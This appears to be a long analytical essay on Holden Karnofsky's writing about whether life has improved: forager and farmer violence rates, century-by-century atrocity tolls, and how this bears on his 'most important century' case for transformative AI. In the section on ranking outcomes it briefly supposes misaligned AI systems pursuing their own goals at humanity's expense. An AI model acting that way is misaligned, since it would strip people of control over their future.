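Thomson and Halstead began their estimate for modern foragers with 49 societies that the anthropologist Christopher Boehm considered most like those of the late Ice Age, because they were mobile and egalitarian and lived entirely on wild food. They found violent death rates for only eight of these, with a median of 124, compared with 595 for small-scale farmers. The eight include all three of Karnofsky's societies, so their evidence partly overlaps with his.

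It is also still fragile. The lowest of the eight rates, 6.6 for the Hadza, counts only killings by other Hadza. Another study attributes 3.2% of Hadza deaths to violence, which would imply a rate of nearly 100 at typical forager mortality.

For skeletons, they adapted a database by Gómez and colleagues. Of 13,732 skeletons from before farming, 1.9% show signs of lethal violence, compared with 5.2% of 12,477 from early farming societies. These are minimum figures, because a killing may leave no mark on bone. For example, *Evidence of neolithic cannibalism among farming communities at El Mirador cave* describes a family of farmers in Spain whom outsiders may have killed and eaten, but nobody has found a fatal wound on the remains.

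Thomson and Halstead guessed that a fifth of killings left no trace on the skeleton, and that decay erased the evidence in 30% to 50% of the remaining cases, depending on the skeleton's age. Adjusting for both raised the estimated share of deaths caused by violence to 3.4% before farming and 9.2% after it. They then multiplied these shares by a typical forager death rate of about 3,000 per 100,000 people a year, which gave 103 and 277 violent deaths per 100,000 people a year.

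| Group | Violent deaths per 100,000 a year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Nomadic foragers, median of 3 societies | 160 | Cold Takes |
| Nomadic foragers, median of 8 societies | 124 | Thomson and Halstead |
| People before farming, from skeletons | 103 | Thomson and Halstead |
| Early farmers, from skeletons | 277 | Thomson and Halstead |
| Recent small-scale farmers, median | 595 | Thomson and Halstead |
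| World, 20th century | 75 | Thomson and Halstead |
| World, 2000–2019 | 8 | Thomson and Halstead |

The adjusted skeleton figures involve a lot of guesswork, but the raw counts also differ by nearly three to one. Massacres account for only part of this gap. Possible massacre sites supply 41% of the violent deaths in the farming sample, and archaeologists may find a mass grave more easily than a single murder victim. Without those deaths, about 3.1% of farmers' skeletons still show signs of lethal violence, compared with 1.9% before farming.

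So violence probably did rise with farming. But Karnofsky guessed that it rose when people settled, and there is little skeletal evidence for that. The Jōmon people of Japan were unusually settled foragers, yet only 0.9% of their skeletons, which span roughly 9,000 years, show lethal violence. The adjusted share is 3.2% for skeletons from before 12,000 BCE, when most people were nomadic, and 3.1% for later foragers, who were more often settled. The earlier figure is based on only two victims among 154 skeletons, though, which is too few to rule out a rise.

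Records of modern foragers offer some support for Karnofsky's view. Every settled forager society that Thomson and Halstead knew of had warfare, but that doesn't establish their rates of violent death. In a footnote to a shorter version of the study for Works in Progress, Halstead and Thomson say they know of no settled or hierarchical foragers with proper data on rates of violence. Without such data, nobody can yet test Karnofsky's doubling directly.

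Pinker (2022), in *A 2022 Update on Rates of Prestate Violence*, lists the same figures and says they confirm his key conclusions. They support his claim that people without a state died by violence more often than people in the 20th century, and much more often than people now. But the rates are far lower than those he had published for foragers. Works in Progress calculates that his original figure of 14% violent deaths implies a rate of at least 420, about four times the new estimate. His updated list also shows a higher rate for farmers than for foragers, as his critics had argued.

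The forager rates of 103 to 124 are fairly close to the 20th century's 75, and medicine could account for the difference. Thomson and Halstead cite a study estimating that US murder rates would be three to five times higher if trauma care had not improved since 1960. Foragers had no surgeons, so their death rate from violence could have been higher even if they attacked each other less often than people did in the 20th century. The comparison with the present is much more reliable, because the forager rates are at least thirteen times as high as today's.

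### Were the nomads really peaceful?

A later critique has also somewhat weakened Fry's side of the argument. Fry and his colleague Patrik Söderberg examined 148 killings in 21 mobile forager societies, found that 55% involved one killer and one victim, and concluded that such people were not particularly warlike. Glowacki (2024), in *The controversial origins of war and peace*, objects that they recorded no war deaths for a society if its ethnography described warfare but mentioned no specific death. They therefore counted the Kaska of North America as having no killings between groups, though their own source describes Kaska warriors scalping enemies and carrying off women.

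Glowacki concludes that small-scale war is older than both farming and settled life. He also argues that colonial rule and powerful farming neighbours could have suppressed raiding among 20th-century foragers. If so, the table's rates for early nomads may be too low, and the rise that followed would be smaller than it appears. But he accepts that farmers and settled foragers appear to have fought more wars.

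Stats and Society's *Pinker is wrong and correct about human war and violence* comes closest to Karnofsky's compromise. It puts nomadic foragers at about 122 and pre-state farmers at 486 to almost 600, with rates falling under states. These estimates come largely from the same datasets as Thomson and Halstead's, so the agreement between the two isn't independent confirmation.

A newer study, *Climate stability and low population pressure predict peaceful interactions over 10,000 years* (McCool, Wilson and colleagues, 2025), analysed injuries on nearly 8,000 skeletons from the Central Andes. People were less likely to have violent injuries when the climate was stable and population density was low. On the coast, the modelled probability of having no injury falls from about 0.83 to 0.70 as density increases. Inland, violent injuries became less common as the population began to grow, until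 density became high. The study doesn't estimate death rates or isolate the effect of settling, but it suggests why violence might have increased as villages became more crowded.

The results also give little support to Hobbes's view that states reduce violence. State organisation made almost no difference on the coast, and inland the probability of peace fell slightly, from 0.72 to 0.71, as states became more complex. McCool and colleagues call this result tentative because their measure of the state was crude. Still, it fits Karnofsky's doubt that the first states made people safer.

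Violence could also change sharply among people who were already farming. *Leveraging Multi‐Isotope Systems to Investigate Conflict* reports that the average number of skull injuries per person in the Nazca highlands of Peru rose from 0.10 to 0.80 between two successive periods before 1450. A change that large could easily make it hard to detect a doubling of violence over thousands of years.

### Wars and atrocities

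The European court records that begin around 1300 show 25 to 55 homicides per 100,000 people a year. Karnofsky estimates that battle deaths might add another 50 in Britain, which would bring the total close to the rates for nomadic foragers. He guesses that by then violence had fallen back to about its original level, before the long decline in European homicide began.

Homicide is only part of the violent death rate, though. In Cold Takes' *Falling everyday violence, bigger wars and atrocities*, Karnofsky points out that Pinker charts the fall in homicide but never adds deaths from wars, genocides and man-made famines to the same chart. Karnofsky tried to do this using the hundred deadliest episodes in Matthew White's book *Atrocities*. He spread each death toll evenly over the episode's years and used world population to calculate a rate for each century. The table shows nine of his 25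 centuries.

| Century (CE) | Deaths per 100,000 a year | Largest episode and its share |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 35.0 | Xin dynasty, China (94%) |
| 8th | 37.6 | An Lushan Rebellion, China (90%) |
| 11th | 3.5 | Middle Eastern slave trade (95%) |
| 13th | 98.0 | Genghis Khan (90%) |
| 14th | 54.7 | Timur (56%) |
| 17th | 104.9 | Fall of the Ming dynasty, China (48%) |
| 18th | 33.3 | Famines in British India (34%) |
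| 19th | 44.6 | Taiping Rebellion, China (36%) |
| 20th | 81.1 | Second World War (33%) |

The Second World War's death rate depends on the period over which it is averaged. The war accounts for 33% of the century's 81.1 deaths per 100,000 people a year, or about 27. White's toll of 66 million gives the same rate when it is spread over a hundred years, at 660,000 a year, and divided by a population of roughly 2.5 billion. Over the seven years that Karnofsky counts for the war, the toll was about 9.4 million a year. With some 2.3 billion people alive, that is around 400 per 100,000, close to the median for the 30 non-state societies.

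Karnofsky found lower figures before the 13th century and no clear trend from then to the 20th. The simple average of his rates is about 10 for the seventeen centuries up to 1200 and about 58 for the eight since. The increase begins at almost the same time as the first evidence of falling homicide, so it may have cancelled much of the benefit of that fall.

Whether the fall in homicide outweighed the increase in deaths from atrocities depends on homicide rates outside Europe, for which Karnofsky has no data. He assumes a worldwide homicide rate of 100 before the 13th century, and his best guess is that only Europe, with about a fifth of the world's people, saw a decline before the Industrial Revolution. Even if Europe's homicide rate had dropped to zero, the world rate would have fallen by only 20, much less than the increase of 48 from atrocities. If homicide had fallen everywhere as it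 did in Europe, the fall could have outweighed the increase. Karnofsky concludes that the overall trend between about 500 BCE and the 18th century, or even later, may have been flat, and his sources can't support a firmer conclusion.

### How far the death tolls could move

Some of the largest numbers are in serious doubt. White attributes 40 million deaths to Genghis Khan, but Karnofsky cites another estimate of 11 to 15 million. Using the lower estimate would cut the 13th-century rate from 98 to between 34 and 43.

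A higher death toll for the An Lushan Rebellion could instead raise the 8th century's rate. White first estimated 36 million deaths, based on the number of people missing from Chinese census records, but later reduced the estimate because officials may have lost track of taxpayers. Karnofsky gives the revised toll as 8 million, though the passage he quotes from White says 13 million. If the table's figure is scaled in proportion, 13 million deaths would raise the century's rate to about 59, and 36 million to about 156, the highest of all.

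Missing records are a more general problem. Karnofsky accepts that many early atrocities went unrecorded, but doubts that any were large enough to rival the biggest ones in the table, since one to three episodes usually account for most of a century's atrocity deaths. This isn't very reassuring, because his full table lists Roman gladiatorial games as the deadliest episode of the 2nd century, with 43% of the world's atrocity deaths. That figure probably reflects how well historians know Rome more than where people were dying.

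The comparison also depends on what counts as an atrocity. White includes famines and slave trades, while the forager rates mostly cover killings. Stats and Society reports an average of about 18.8 deaths per 100,000 a year from wars, genocides and other armed conflicts between 1400 and 2000. Karnofsky's rates for the same six centuries average about 53. With the narrower count, a fall in homicide would have far fewer deaths to offset.

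### Rarer and larger catastrophes

Homicide and war deaths have both been low since the mid-20th century compared with the other figures in these tables. Karnofsky is reluctant to call this a lasting decline because wars and atrocities are so volatile. His rates for the 10th and 11th centuries are both about 3.5, but in the 13th century the Mongol conquests helped push the rate to 98. He suggests that stronger states have reduced everyday violence while creating "more and more infrequent risks of larger and larger catastrophes".

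The first half of this suggestion has good support, at least in Europe, but his own table gives less support to the second half. In the table, Genghis Khan's conquests account for about 88 deaths per 100,000 people worldwide per year in their century, the fall of the Ming dynasty for about 50 in its century, and the Second World War for about 27. Even with the lowest of the tolls above for Genghis Khan, the 20th century's worst episode was only slightly larger by this measure than the 13th's.

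The case that catastrophes are getting larger therefore depends mainly on what modern weapons could do. Karnofsky cites Toby Ord's argument in *The Precipice* that the risk of a disaster killing a large fraction of humanity may be higher now than ever before. Thomson and Halstead make a similar point about nuclear weapons, and cite estimates of around a 1 in 10 chance of a war between great powers in the next 30 years. One such war could undo the 21st century's low average.

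## What do the findings imply about progress and the most important century?

The growth of knowledge that produced vaccines and plentiful food also produced nuclear weapons. Karnofsky calls this growth "empowerment", meaning people's increasing wealth and technical ability to do what they want. In *Summary of history (empowerment and well-being lens)*, he says one can be confident that later periods of history had more people and more empowerment than earlier ones. He is not confident that they also had greater well-being, and much of his doubt about future technology comes from that difference.

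### From past progress to the next technology

An optimist could argue from history in three steps:

1. When people gained knowledge and technical power, their lives got better.
2. This happened over a very long time and in many kinds of society, so it probably reflects something lasting about people and technology.
3. The next large gain in power will therefore probably make life better too.

Karnofsky says he used to lean more towards this view. He now doubts the first step, because empowerment grew for at least ten thousand years but life clearly improved only in the last few centuries. Farming may even have made life worse. Without the first step, the second has little support, and the third is a guess based on one unusual period.

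Medicine is a good example of how long knowledge can grow before it helps anyone. By Karnofsky's account, doctors achieved very little for thousands of years, and surgery may have killed as many people as it saved. Anaesthesia and antiseptic surgery arrived only in the mid-19th century, and he isn't sure that life expectancy improved at all before then. But he cites an analysis that values the last century's increase in life expectancy about as highly as all the measured growth in world output over the same period.

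More power might not help the average person. New ways to produce things or organise people often benefit those who already have power, as when early rulers lived off other people's grain. People may also spend the time that machines save them on competing with each other for money and status.

If we count only the great jumps in human power, there have been two, farming and industry, and only industry clearly made life better. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the probability that the next trial succeeds as (successes + 1) ÷ (trials + 2), which gives 50% after one success in two trials and 75% after two in two. These figures are only illustrative, since farming and AI are hardly repeat trials of the same thing. But they suggest that Karnofsky's point doesn't depend much on his shaky finding about farming, because even two good outcomes wouldn't justify much confidence about a third.

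An optimist can reply that the industrial era shouldn't count as one case, because it includes thousands of inventions. Countries that industrialised late, under very different governments, also mostly saw similar gains in health and schooling. This is a good reason to expect ordinary new technologies to help, but a weaker reason to expect a sudden leap in technology to help, because those countries borrowed many of the same technologies and usually had decades to deal with side effects such as air pollution.

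Karnofsky rejects the confident belief that science and technology have always been beneficial and always will be, but this does not amount to opposing technology. He agrees that people are too quick to complain that things are getting worse, and says there is no past paradise to return to by undoing modernity.

Weak evidence that something will help is not evidence that it will do harm. Caution needs a further reason, such as a risk that mistakes will be impossible to correct, and Karnofsky gives that reason in his "Most Important Century" series.

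### The Most Important Century

In *The "most important century" blog post series*, Karnofsky summarises his case that this century could be the most important ever for humanity. He starts from world economic growth, which has been a few percent a year for as long as anyone alive can remember. This is very fast by historical standards and can't continue for another 10,000 years. At 2% a year, the economy would grow by a factor of about 10^86 in that time, but the galaxy contains fewer than about 10^70 atoms. Growth must eventually slow or collapse, though it might speed up a great deal first.

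Karnofsky thinks AI could cause the speed-up by restoring an old feedback loop. For most of history, more food meant more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas produced more food. In his simplified example, eight people have eight ideas, and each idea raises food output by half. Output goes from 8 units to 205, which feeds 205 people, who have 205 ideas. The loop stopped a couple of hundred years ago, when population growth began to level off and extra resources made people richer instead of more numerous. If AI systems could do the work of researchers, people could use extra resources to run more AI, which could again produce more ideas.

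Karnofsky uses the term PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement) for a system that could fully automate research. His *Weak point in "most important century"* (October 2021) named full automation as the weakest point of the series. Full automation matters because any step in research that still needed people could hold back everything else.

By late 2026, AI was doing a substantial share of research at some companies, though people still supervised the work. That is well short of the full automation Karnofsky's argument depends on.

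Finally, Karnofsky argues that the results could be permanent. His main example is "digital people", conscious minds made of software that someone could copy, run at different speeds or reset. They could live without disease or poverty. But whoever controlled their virtual world could make that control permanent, and such a civilization could spread through the galaxy and last for a very long time.

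*How to make the best of the most important century?* ranks several ways the change could go. The worst is misaligned AI, in which AI systems pursue their own goals at humanity's expense. The second worst is a scramble in which rival countries or groups expand as fast as they can, possibly to the point of war. Negotiated rules would be better, and the best outcome would be enough cooperation to delay anything irreversible while people decide what sort of future they want.

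The same post gives Karnofsky's 2021 forecasts for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He put the chance at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

### Does either series depend on the other?

Karnofsky planned the two series separately. *First Post* (2021), which introduced the blog that July, lists one series on the most important century and another on whether the world has improved over time. The roadmap for the first, Karnofsky's *"Most important century" series* (2021), is dated 30 June. He had finished that series by 28 September, a week before the first of the eight posts on well-being.

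"Has Life Gotten Better?" and the Most Important Century series do not rely on each other's conclusions. The five main claims in Karnofsky's summary of the Most Important Century concern how strange the future could be, how soon it could arrive, when AI might bring it about, why such wild claims deserve attention and how unprepared people are. None depends on whether life got better or worse in the past. The posts on well-being assess foragers, farmers and the industrial era without assuming anything about AI.

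The series and Karnofsky's "most important century" argument have a common origin. A few years before starting the blog, Karnofsky summarised human history in one large table, listing the most important events for empowerment and well-being in each period. He gave one column to all of prehistory, three to the first 6,000 years of civilization, two to the next 300 years and six to the 200 years since. Karnofsky says this project first made him feel that "we live in a special time". He has also said that digital people would be a giant burst of empowerment, and that he wanted to know whether earlier bursts could help predict how it would go.

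Even if Karnofsky's historical findings are wrong and life has improved steadily since the first farms, growth at today's rate still can't last 10,000 years, AI could still automate research, and the resulting changes could still be fast and permanent. Misaligned AI would also remain a danger. People would be losing power to machines, so even a reliable rule that people do well when they gain power wouldn't apply.

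The findings matter most if AI stays under human control. A steady record of improvement would then be some reason to expect people to use their new abilities well, but the actual record is less reassuring. If foragers had lived better than people do today, Karnofsky's claims about AI would still hold, but the case for caution would be stronger.

Errors in estimates of the economy's size over thousands of years would do more damage. Those estimates show growth speeding up in the past, which is part of the support for the idea that it could speed up sharply in the future. The summary chart of well-being relies on similar estimates, which are very rough for early periods. If the economic estimates were badly wrong, the long-run pattern of acceleration would be less convincing, but the argument that AI could restart the feedback loop doesn't depend on them.

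### The world as a ship

Karnofsky interrupted the well-being series with *Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny*, a post on why long-run trends matter. He compares the world to a ship and describes five ways to try to make life better for the people aboard. The best way depends on where the ship is going and who decides, and people with different views of history will disagree about that.

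| Approach | What it means in the world | View of history that favours it | Karnofsky's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rowing: go faster | Advance science, technology and growth | Greater wealth and ability have made life better | Good so far, but he is wary of sudden acceleration |
| Steering: choose a better destination | Anticipate events such as climate change or advanced AI, and act early | People can foresee some decisive events in time to change them | Strongly in favour, despite a poor record |
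| Anchoring: stay put | Prevent change, or return to life a generation or two ago | Life was recently better, and change has done harm | Usually against |
| Equity: treat people on board more fairly | Redistribute wealth and support disadvantaged groups | Efforts to share the gains have helped a great deal | Usually in favour |
| Mutiny: challenge who runs the ship | Replace basic systems such as capitalism | So-called progress has mostly served a bad system | Sceptical of revolution |

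Karnofsky's case for rowing is modest: "We don't know why, but it seems to be going well." He says that in the year 0, it would have been far from obvious to him that more wealth and technology would improve life. He also understands why people distrust the idea, since many of its keenest supporters are investors and company founders who got rich by following it.

Advocates of progress can make a stronger case than this, because they can explain why particular inventions helped. Electric generators, chemical plants and container ships solve practical problems, some of them matters of life and death. Poverty was the normal human condition until recently, as Karnofsky stresses when he rejects the idea that capitalism caused it. Delay also harms people, since many children go without a vaccine that arrives ten years late. These are good arguments for most research, but they rely on inventions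 whose effects people already know, so they are of limited help in judging something as unfamiliar as PASTA.

Karnofsky credits much of the improvement of the last two centuries to equity, including civil rights movements, social safety nets and foreign aid, and calls its record very good, so the period isn't evidence for rowing alone, either. If he is right, wealth did so much good partly because people fought over how to share it, and a future gain in power might help far less if nobody had the leverage to demand a share.

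Steering has a much poorer record. Karnofsky considers communism, which was supposed to lead to a particular ideal society, an embarrassing example. He also says people have found few, if any, clear cases of someone foreseeing a development more than 10 or 20 years away and successfully changing it. The possible cases he mentions include early action to protect the ozone layer and efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

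Karnofsky favours steering anyway, mainly because he thinks some decisive events are now easier to foresee. In his view, rowing worked better in the past, when the ship was on the open sea and nobody could see much ahead, but climate change and advanced AI are now visible enough to prepare for. He adds that forecasters have become more rigorous and that few people are trying to steer, apart from longtermists, who give great weight to how their actions affect the very long-run future. Many longtermists want to speed up some technologies and slow down others, depending on the dangers of each.

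One critic of the post thinks Karnofsky judged steering on too narrow a set of cases and conflated two skills, seeing a problem and solving it. Abolitionists, environmentalists and campaigners for women's rights were all right that something was going wrong. Even Marx's fear that capitalism would impoverish workers may have been reasonable, and may have failed to come true partly because labour movements acted on it. On this account, the disasters came from broad plans based on grand theories, while narrow, concrete efforts did much better. Preparing for pandemics is therefore safer steering than asking humanity to pause and reflect on its future.

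Many of these examples don't quite answer Karnofsky. Abolitionists, whose work he would call equity, were fighting an existing evil and didn't need to predict anything decades away. The distinction between narrow and broad plans is more useful, and it raises an awkward problem for longtermists. People who believe that the whole future is at stake may ignore signs that their own policies are doing harm, much as believers in earlier utopias did. The critic also admits that the sample is biased, because people tend to forget movements that predicted the wrong problem.

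Another suggestion is to add a sixth category, maintenance, to the analogy. Much useful work keeps the ship afloat, such as running hospitals, repairing water pipes and vaccinating each new generation, and it doesn't belong under anchoring, which means resisting change. The addition fits the history of well-being, since many of the gains since 1800 would disappear quickly if this work stopped.

People who agree on steering can still disagree about the direction. In *How to make the best of the most important century?*, Karnofsky contrasts a "caution" frame, where the main danger is developing AI too fast, with a "competition" frame, where the main question is which country or company gets there first. Caution is a reason to slow down and build trust between rivals, while competition is often a reason to speed up one's own side. He gives weight to both, but worries that people will overrate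 competition because it is easier to get excited about beating the bad guys.

### Karnofsky's later statements

Karnofsky returned to these subjects in August 2025, when Spencer Greenberg interviewed him for the Clearer Thinking episode *The most important century (with Holden Karnofsky)*. The episode covers whether quality of life is still improving and how reliable the measures are. According to an automated summary, he still thought that growth had generally been good and that farming may have made life worse, with more killing and perhaps poorer nutrition. If the summary is accurate, he had become more inclined to think that farming worsened nutrition, because in 2021 he had found no clear change in height.

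According to the summary, he also warned that technology can create new traps, such as social media and processed food, though societies can often repair the damage through regulation. He wanted special caution with AI and biological weapons but did not want to slow innovation in general. He said that people imagining the future think of the world they know, but "all they've ever known is a tiny fraction of human history."

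He was blunter in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July and released that October. Wiblin, the host, asked how well humanity was handling the arrival of AI, and Karnofsky put it close to 0 on a scale of 0 to 10. He said he didn't want to sound suspicious of technology in general. For most technologies, including many that governments now regulate heavily, he would prefer people to go ahead and fix problems as they come up. He sees AI as different because it could be only the second species ever able to transform the world. He still gave roughly even odds of things going well if humanity remains reckless.

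This is close to what he wrote in 2021, when he supported rowing in general and feared a sudden acceleration. His circumstances have changed more, because his employer, Anthropic, is competing to build the most advanced AI. He told Wiblin that if Anthropic dropped out, most of its rivals would be delighted and keep racing, and that a leading company can develop cheap safety measures for others to copy. That may well be right, but he has a large financial stake in the company through his wife, and in 2021 he warned that the competition frame tends to steer people toward exciting and lucrative work.
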